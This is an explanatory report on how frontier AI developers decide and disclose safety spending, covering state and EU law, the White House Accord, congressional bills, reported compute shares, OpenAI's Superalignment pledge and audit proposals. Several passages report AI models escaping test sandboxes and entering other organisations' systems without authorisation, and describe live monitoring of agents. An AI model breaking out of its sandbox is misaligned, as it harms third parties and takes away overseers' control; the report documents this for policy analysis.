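# Safety spending by frontier AI developers in the absence of binding standards

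## Who decides on safety spending, and what the law requires

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies building the most capable AI systems. Their safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time they devote to making those systems less likely to cause serious harm, along with the delays they accept for that purpose. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires a company to spend a particular amount on safety. Executives and boards choose the amount while their companies compete with one another for customers, staff and investment.

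A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk merged into SpaceX in early 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France also train very large models. Lawmakers tend to define frontier developers by numerical thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

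Company law gives the people in charge wide discretion over safety spending. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's main business took the same form in October 2025. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Under either form, a board could probably defend spending heavily on safety or spending very little.

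Most of what a frontier developer has to allocate is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that it uses to train and run models. Compute has three main uses:

- **Serving customers.** Every answer a chatbot gives, and every step an AI agent takes, requires running the model on chips. This work brings in the revenue.
- **Capability research.** Developers use compute for the large training runs that produce new models, and for many smaller experiments in search of better methods.
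- **Safety research.** Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, study their inner workings and build systems that watch for misbehaviour.

The same chips can often do any of these jobs, so the company cannot sell the computing time it uses for safety research or put it into its next model. Some uses are hard to classify. A filter that checks customers' requests for signs of weapons work runs every time the model does, so its cost may be counted in the budget for serving customers. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. None of the laws described below requires a company to publish how it splits its compute.

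The harms at issue are catastrophic risks, of which Anthropic lists four. Models could make it much easier to develop biological weapons. They could help attackers find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids run on. Developers could lose control of systems that act outside their supervision. The fourth risk, the automation of AI research, matters mainly because it could amplify the other three. Companies also spend money on child protection and consumer complaints, but those raise different questions, and Anthropic's proposal leaves them to other laws.

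Safety spending only makes sense if it can reduce the risk of disaster. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this risk is not fixed. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can inspect it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has an interest in this view because his company sells frontier models, but developers do seem able to reduce some of the risk, for example by paying for better isolation of test environments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test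 environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

### What existing laws require

"Absence of binding standards" here means that no rule fixes how safe a model must be or how much a company must spend on making it safe. Frontier developers do have other legal duties.

Other industries have rules that set a level of safety or a level of spending. Aviation regulators approve a large airliner only if a system failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer decides how much to spend to meet that standard. American health insurers must spend at least 80 or 85 per cent of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving it, or refund the difference. Frontier AI developers face neither kind of rule.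 Existing laws mostly require them to write down and publish what they do about safety, and to report when things go wrong.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the model for similar American laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, at what point it considers a capability dangerous, and how it will then respond. It must also follow that framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

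That last duty makes the law stronger than a rule that only required disclosure. But the company writes the framework, chooses the thresholds, and can later weaken both as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A developer with a thin framework and a small safety team can comply fully. $1 million is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer, describes the "evidence dilemma" that led SB 53's drafters to this design. A government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits. Under SB 53, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check the claims, and lawmakers can use what is learned to write later laws.

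New York and Illinois have followed. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have set a standard for the level of safety, though a vague one, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

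Observers of these laws disagree about whether disclosure is enough. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Anthropic supported the state laws but now considers transparency alone insufficient, and wants governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, with penalties that scale with a company's worldwide revenue. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that went further and asked for mandatory standards set by the government. The signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep even their own commitments. Bailey's point about speed is a good argument against writing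 technical detail into statute, but a weaker one against a rule that sets the required result and leaves the method open, as the aviation rule does. Such a rule requires a way to measure the risk, though, and nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly as precisely as an aircraft failure rate.

The European Union comes closest to a binding standard. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect them against theft, and "assess and mitigate" risks on a European scale. The duty to mitigate goes beyond disclosure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market. Yet the Act sets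 no figure for acceptable risk. Most large developers show compliance through a code of practice under which each company defines the risks it will accept. The Commission could in time turn the duty to mitigate into something like a standard by rejecting the criteria that companies propose.

The United States has no federal statute on frontier safety, and for much of the past year the federal government worked against the state laws. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 executive order aimed at the costs of complying with different state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's SB 53 stayed in force.

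### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration sought a pledge from AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the event, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

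The text runs to about a page. Mascellino describes the four layers of controls and audits that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
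2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility that governments will one day turn its measures into law.

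Trump's AI "constitution" creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Because the promise was public, a company that broke it might conceivably face a claim for misleading consumers or investors. Such a claim would penalize the misleading statement but would not dictate the size of the company's safety budget.

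The Accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October by telling developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December it agreed a timetable with the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is less firm, as the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for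 external auditor*.

These steps cost money, and a company that had no outside auditor in November will have to pay for one. But the timetable doesn't set a deadline for the audit, a size for the internal team, or the content of the minimum standards. The auditor will check a company's controls against standards the company wrote. That is also the weak point of SB 53, but here no attorney general can enforce the standards.

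### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest proposal. It relies on independent organisations to verify companies' claims and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that officials have some informal say over releases. The Accord, as reported, gives officials no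 say over releases.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or to limit the inputs used to develop them. A cap on inputs comes closer than anything else proposed to regulating how a developer divides its resources, though it would work by restraining capability research. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills sets a minimum for safety spending.

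It is uncertain whether these bills will pass. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

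Even so, the politics have moved quickly. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override a stronger state law. The heads of the leading developers have also been asking for rules. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about how large a role the federal government should have.

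For now, each company decides how much to spend on safety, and anyone judging that decision has to look beyond the law. They need to answer three questions. What is a developer obliged to do, both when its rivals do their part and when they don't? What does its spending achieve, given that a catastrophe could come from a rival's model as easily as from its own? And how should it divide that spending among the many kinds of work that might reduce the danger?

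## What counts as safety spending, and how much is reported

Frontier developers have no common definition of safety spending, and the few figures they have published measure different things. A useful definition covers five kinds of cost: research on making models safe, testing, safeguards and monitoring for models in use, security, and delays accepted for safety reasons.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a developer divides its compute and defines safety research as work that builds knowledge that lowers the later hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, given that none has occurred yet. Looking inside a model for signs that it is hiding its aims would count, as would finding a better way to train models not to cheat.

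Testing shows a developer how dangerous a particular model is. For example, staff may run trials comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Testing reduces risk only when someone acts on the results, but without it a developer wouldn't know when to act.

Safeguards and monitoring run for as long as the model is in use, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers figures that Anthropic published in September. In August, Anthropic's live monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. Another system reviews agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. Machines do nearly all of the checking, so compute probably costs more than salaries.

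Security includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model. It also includes keeping models inside their sandboxes, the isolated environments where they are tested. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026).

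Accepted delay is the hardest of the five to see in a company's accounts because it involves no payment. A company that holds back a finished model for a month loses a month of sales and perhaps some of its lead. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems.

These costs come in different units. One can add salaries to chip rental, but adding a two-week delay means putting a price on it, and that price depends on what rivals do in the meantime. This is one reason people usually talk about a safety share, meaning safety spending as a fraction of some total, and usually calculate it for compute alone.

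### Hard cases

Much of the work that makes AI safer also makes money, so a company that counted everything that lowers risk could include a good deal of ordinary product development. If it counted only what it meant as safety work, outsiders would have to take its word about its motives. A reasonable rule is to count a cost in full when the company bears it to reduce the chance of serious harm, and to count only the extra cost when the company would have done most of the work anyway. Climate funds apply a similar test, called additionality, when they ask whether someone would have built a wind farm without their money.

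In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 partly as safety work, because it lets people teach a system goals they would struggle to write down. It also helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that people pay for. A developer that cared only about revenue would still do most of this training today, so most of the cost shouldn't count as safety spending. The extra cost of teaching a model to refuse help with a biological weapon should count, as should the sales the company loses when the model wrongly refuses to help a legitimate biologist.

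The overlap also matters for anyone who wants to set a safety share in advance. Among the constant shares that Gan tested, choosing one before knowing how well safety research works was only slightly worse than choosing one with that knowledge, except when the safety work also advanced capability. In that case, some of the compute set aside for safety speeds up the arrival of the systems it is meant to make safe.

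Security that protects trade secrets is harder to classify. A developer would guard its model weights even if they were harmless, because a rival could use them. But if someone steals the weights and uses them in an attack, the victims suffer harm that the company does not. Whatever the company spends on security beyond its own commercial need is therefore safety spending. Probably nobody, even inside the company, could say exactly how much that is, so it makes sense to report security on a separate line. Isolating test environments is easier to classify, because a sandbox that keeps a hacking model off the internet protects few trade secrets, although it does help protect the company's reputation and perhaps prevents a lawsuit.

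A company may delay a release for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of chips, a product that isn't good enough yet, or a marketing decision. Delay counts as safety spending only if the company would otherwise have gone ahead sooner. The best outside evidence of this is a stated condition for ending the delay. OpenAI said that it slowed its training in August to meet "alignment, security and monitoring standards", which is more informative than a general statement about caution but isn't a test that an outsider could apply. How much a company gives up also depends on how it uses its chips during the delay. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold but ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, as Constantin described. A company that moves the idle chips to other capability research gives up less than the length of the delay suggests.

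### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most direct figure for a safety share. About 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. The other two measurements were how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI systems, and how well the company oversees its agents.

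That fraction is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic also reported that about 12 per cent of the compute behind research and development done by AI systems themselves went to safety. This share is twice as large, perhaps because the narrower total omits the largest training runs.

According to IT之家, Anthropic called its estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers (models that screen for misuse). Anthropic added that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. That seems right, since a team studying how a model reaches its answers may need many skilled people and relatively few chips. Safety could therefore take up a much larger share of Anthropic's staff time than of its compute,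 but none of the three measurements covers staff time or money.

A single week is also a small sample. Large training runs start and stop, so the safety share would be lower in a week with a run in progress than in a week without one, even if the safety teams did the same work. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. For now the 6 per cent figure is self-reported, though a company making up a figure to impress people would probably have chosen a higher one.

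On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covered, and that the company would not bill customers for this.

OpenAI's 20 per cent and Anthropic's 6 per cent are not comparable, so they do not show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety. Anthropic counted safety research, but not its classifiers, as a share of all its research and development compute. OpenAI left out research and compared the cost of monitoring with the cost of the monitored work alone. If that work takes up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would add 2 per cent to the company's total. If it takes up half, monitoring would add 10 per cent. OpenAI has not said which is closer.

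An overhead also differs from a share. If a job needs 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, the overhead is 20 per cent, but monitoring accounts for 20 of the 120 units used, or about 17 per cent. A company could truthfully report that, in the same week, it used 6 per cent of its research compute for safety research and monitoring added a 20 per cent overhead to its riskiest jobs.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

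The best-known promise to devote a set share of resources to safety went wrong partly because nobody had settled questions like these. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

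The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. A few days later, the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. The sources said the team got a much smaller allocation through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused, even though its total use was far below the promised level. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

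The wording of the pledge was ambiguous. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", meaning the chips that OpenAI had lined up by July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of what it had at the start is only 2.5 per cent of what it has three years later.

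On the most generous reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute in the first year and still kept its promise by July 2027. That defence is hard to sustain because the company closed the team ten months into the four years. OpenAI would have to show that the compute went to the same research elsewhere.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike had already said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and the staff forced the board to bring Altman back, but one said it had existed from the start. All of them agreed that the team got far less than 20 per cent. Kahn's report is good evidence of a large shortfall, but it doesn't give the amount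 the team received.

It also does not establish how much OpenAI spent on safety as a whole. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by describing an approach with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That shift moves spending from research to testing. Counting only research would therefore show a cut, though total spending across all five kinds of cost might have fallen less or not at all.

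### Counting publications and grading companies

Where companies publish no figures, outsiders have looked for substitutes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) counted the companies' publications. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023. He had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its proportion of safety work had changed over time.

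The results contradicted the companies' reputations. OpenAI's proportion was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Anthropic's had fallen steadily, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the count isn't precise enough to rank them.

Finke acknowledged that the exercise measured something accurately but that its connection to the thing of interest was doubtful. A blog post on a company's front page counted the same as a paper in an index, though the two represent very different amounts of work. Titles can mislead, and a model given only titles can't correct for that. Finke also suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while the teams behind products such as Claude Code published more.

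Readers raised two further problems. Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site that Finke's program did not search, so the count probably understates Anthropic's share and may have exaggerated the decline. Also, all three companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because it is commercially valuable, but they publish safety research and scientific work such as DeepMind's more freely. Even a perfect count of publications would therefore miss much of the capability research needed to calculate safety's share. One commenter concluded that public data can't answer the question, which seems right for the share of effort at any one moment. A trend within one company could still be informative if its publishing habits stayed the same, but Finke attributes Anthropic's decline to a change in those habits.

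Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of the exercise. The index is more thorough, but it doesn't measure spending. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six domains, which contain 37 indicators in total, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblowing policies, watermarks on AI output and the military use of models. No indicator measures budget, headcount or share of compute. The closest are a company's technical safety research and its support for outside safety researchers.

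Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades can reflect results that spending figures miss, since a company may spend heavily and achieve little. The institute also reported finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which suggests that the company spends little on safety.

The grades have clear defects as a proxy for spending. Some indicators are cheap to satisfy. Ten concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which four of the nine companies did not. Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs almost nothing compared with a week of frontier training. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't work out how much of Anthropic's lead over Meta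 reflects research and how much reflects openness.

### How an audit could verify a safety share

A reliable safety share would have to come from the company's own records and be checked by someone else. Compute is the natural place to start. *verification of frontier ai* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists it among the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for publishing its compute split, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Staff time is harder to check, because a researcher can divide a day between safety and capability work and leave little record of the split.

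*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Its four-step method is meant to verify that companies are limiting capability research, but the records it uses would also show how much compute goes to safety.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). A research job's entry records who owns it, which chips it used and when, its code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that it started. An entry for customer use records whether the output later feeds into training. An entry for monitoring points to the work that it monitors.
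2. The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, for instance because of downtime or because new racks were not yet in use.
3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work. Larger projects have a greater chance of selection.
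4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a company might publish:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, output later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
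| Idle | 7% |

Suppose for simplicity that all the "other research and development" is safety research. The company can then truthfully report four different figures without changing how it uses its chips. Safety research takes 4 per cent of all its compute, or about 6 per cent of its research and development compute, the same as Anthropic's figure. Counting classifiers as safety raises the share of all compute to 8 per cent, and excluding idle chips and compute used to serve customers from the total raises it to 11 per cent.

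Some jobs will be hard to sort. Dean and Larsen class any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend the same bias. They would rather class some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, because companies will adjust or redescribe their activities to fit whatever definition applies. The safest rule would class everything a company does as capability work, but that would leave no room for safety research, so they accept a more complicated rule. They also suggest ignoring jobs that use very little compute, since misclassifying one hardly changes the total.

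A rule biased in this way gives a company no credit for safety research that also makes its models more useful, and some of the most valuable safety research may be of that kind. A developer trying to raise its published share of safety spending would have a reason to avoid such work. But the opposite rule would be worse, because developers could claim some safety benefit for almost any capability project.

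Dean and Larsen list seven ways a company could cheat their method and worry particularly about two. In one, the company runs capability research on compute outside the log, for instance on a partner's chips. In the other, it classifies capability work as something else. For example, a team might build difficult programming tasks under the heading of safety testing and later use them to train the next model. The record of code, data and linked jobs should help an auditor catch this, since it would show the same tasks in a training run.

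Once a published number matters, managers will tend to describe borderline projects in whatever way improves it, even if they don't lie outright. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to state explicitly in the disclosure that they are not using outside compute or mislabelling their research. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully to avoid signing something false. Executives might still lie, or staff might hide work from them.

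Dean and Larsen don't think that the four steps alone would withstand determined cheating. They argue that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent, even under heavy pressure to cheat. That may well be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research, which is what they designed the method for, but it is less adequate for verifying the share spent on safety. If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, it is larger than the whole safety research budget in their example, and an auditor could not reliably tell a company that spends 4 per cent from one that spends 8. The same audit would probably have exposed a failure to deliver 20 per cent, if the company had first specified what the 20 per cent was a share of.

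## Which parts of safety are public goods

Economists define a public good as one that is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from benefiting. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, gives star-gazing as an example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person watching a meteor shower doesn't reduce what others can see, and nobody can charge them for the view. Because people can enjoy such goods without paying, markets usually supply too little of them.

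Many goods meet only one of the two conditions for a public good. Anyone may fish on the high seas, but each catch leaves fewer fish for others. A satellite network can add a subscriber without worsening service for the others, but its operator can cut off people who don't pay. Economists call goods like the satellite network club goods.

### Applying the tests to safety spending

The things a developer buys with its safety budget fail both tests for a public good. A chip running one company's experiment can't run another's at the same time, and a researcher who works for Anthropic isn't available to Google. Safety spending therefore provides a public good only if its results are public, and that varies a good deal from one kind of spending to another.

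A published research method is a public good because any developer can read the paper and use the method without leaving less of it for others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread in this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes it as still central to frontier systems.

A safety method that a developer keeps secret is still non-rival, since a second company could use it without stopping the first. But the developer can exclude others, at least until staff change jobs or competitors work out the method themselves. The developer therefore largely decides whether the method becomes a public good. Sharing is easier when the method gives little competitive advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, compares such methods to the safety information that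 Boeing and Airbus share while competing with each other.

Testing produces a result for one model and a procedure that others could reuse. The result mainly helps the company decide whether to release that model, although news of an unexpected failure can alert rivals whose models have the same flaw. Sharing the procedure is like sharing any other method, except that publishing the exact test questions can make the test less useful. The questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they have already seen the answers. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some of their questions secret.

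Safeguards and monitoring protect narrower groups. A filter on OpenAI's models has no effect on Google's. Most of the benefit goes to OpenAI, which avoids scandals and lawsuits, and to the people its models might otherwise have harmed. The benefit to those people can be large, but many of them have no dealings with OpenAI and pay nothing for the protection. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. Companies have too little reason to provide these benefits because they aren't paid for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists externalities among the market failures in AI.

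Security is similar, since protecting one company's model weights does not make other companies' weights any safer. Delaying a model's release protects the public from that model while the delay lasts. It helps other developers only if the company publishes something it learned in the meantime, or if they delay too.

Any of these kinds of spending may also lower the chance of a global catastrophe, and that benefit passes both tests. If Anthropic makes it less likely that someone will use its model to start a pandemic, a farmer in Peru becomes safer, and this takes no protection away from a nurse in Norway. Anthropic also can't withhold the protection from either of them, or from xAI's shareholders. So even an internal safeguard that no rival could copy contributes to a public good.

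The industry's reputation is a public good on a smaller scale. Customers and politicians often judge AI companies as a group, so a good reputation benefits every developer, including those that did nothing to earn it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, compares developers with the owners of American nuclear plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The precedent is not encouraging, because they acted only after the accident.

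### How separate efforts combine

The effect of one developer's contribution depends on how contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules, under which the amount available to everyone is the sum of the individual contributions, the smallest of them, or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the builders' work, total effort counts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy attacks its lowest point, the weakest effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best single effort counts.

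Barrett finds all three kinds of public good among the world's shared problems. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, whichever country makes them. Smallpox remained a threat until the last country eliminated it. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines that the whole world now uses.

AI incident reports work roughly like cuts in greenhouse gases. Each account of a model escaping its test environment adds to what everyone knows about such failures, and it matters little which company supplied it. Protection against misuse is closer to eradicating smallpox. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model that will provide it, so strict filters on four models achieve little if a fifth has none. A fundamental technical advance, such as a practical way to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits, might work like the polio vaccine,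 because only one team has to find it.

The knowledge of how to make the polio vaccine came from a single best effort, but eradicating the disease is a weakest-link problem, because the virus can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Safety methods could easily follow the same pattern, with the most able team discovering a method and the developer least willing to use it limiting how much good it does.

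The rule also affects how much people contribute. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, so nobody can rely on others to make up for their own shortfall.

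Whether this is reassuring about misuse depends largely on how much the participants differ. In Varian's model, participant *i* receives a value *v*ᵢ if the system works and bears a cost *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort. Each participant's preferred level of effort rises with the ratio *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the smallest contribution, so the participant with the lowest ratio sets the reliability of the whole system. Among AI developers, that would be the company that sees the least benefit from safety relative to its cost. Varian also shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of participants grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio.

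### An example with three developers

The overall risk of catastrophe doesn't fit any of the three rules exactly. Suppose that three developers could each independently cause a global catastrophe, with chances of 2, 2 and 10 per cent over some period. The chance that all three avoid causing one is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 86.4 per cent, which leaves a joint risk of about 13.6 per cent. These figures are invented to make it easier to compare the effects of different improvements.

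| Change | Joint risk |
|---|---|
| None | 13.6% |
| One careful developer halves its risk | 12.7% |
| Both careful developers halve their risks | 11.8% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 8.8% |
| All three halve their risks | 6.9% |

Under a pure weakest-link rule, the joint risk would be the careless developer's 10 per cent, and nothing the careful developers did would change it. In the example, however, the joint risk is close to the sum of all three developers' risks. Cutting a careful developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the joint risk by about 0.88 points, compared with about 0.96 points for the same cut to the careless developer's risk.

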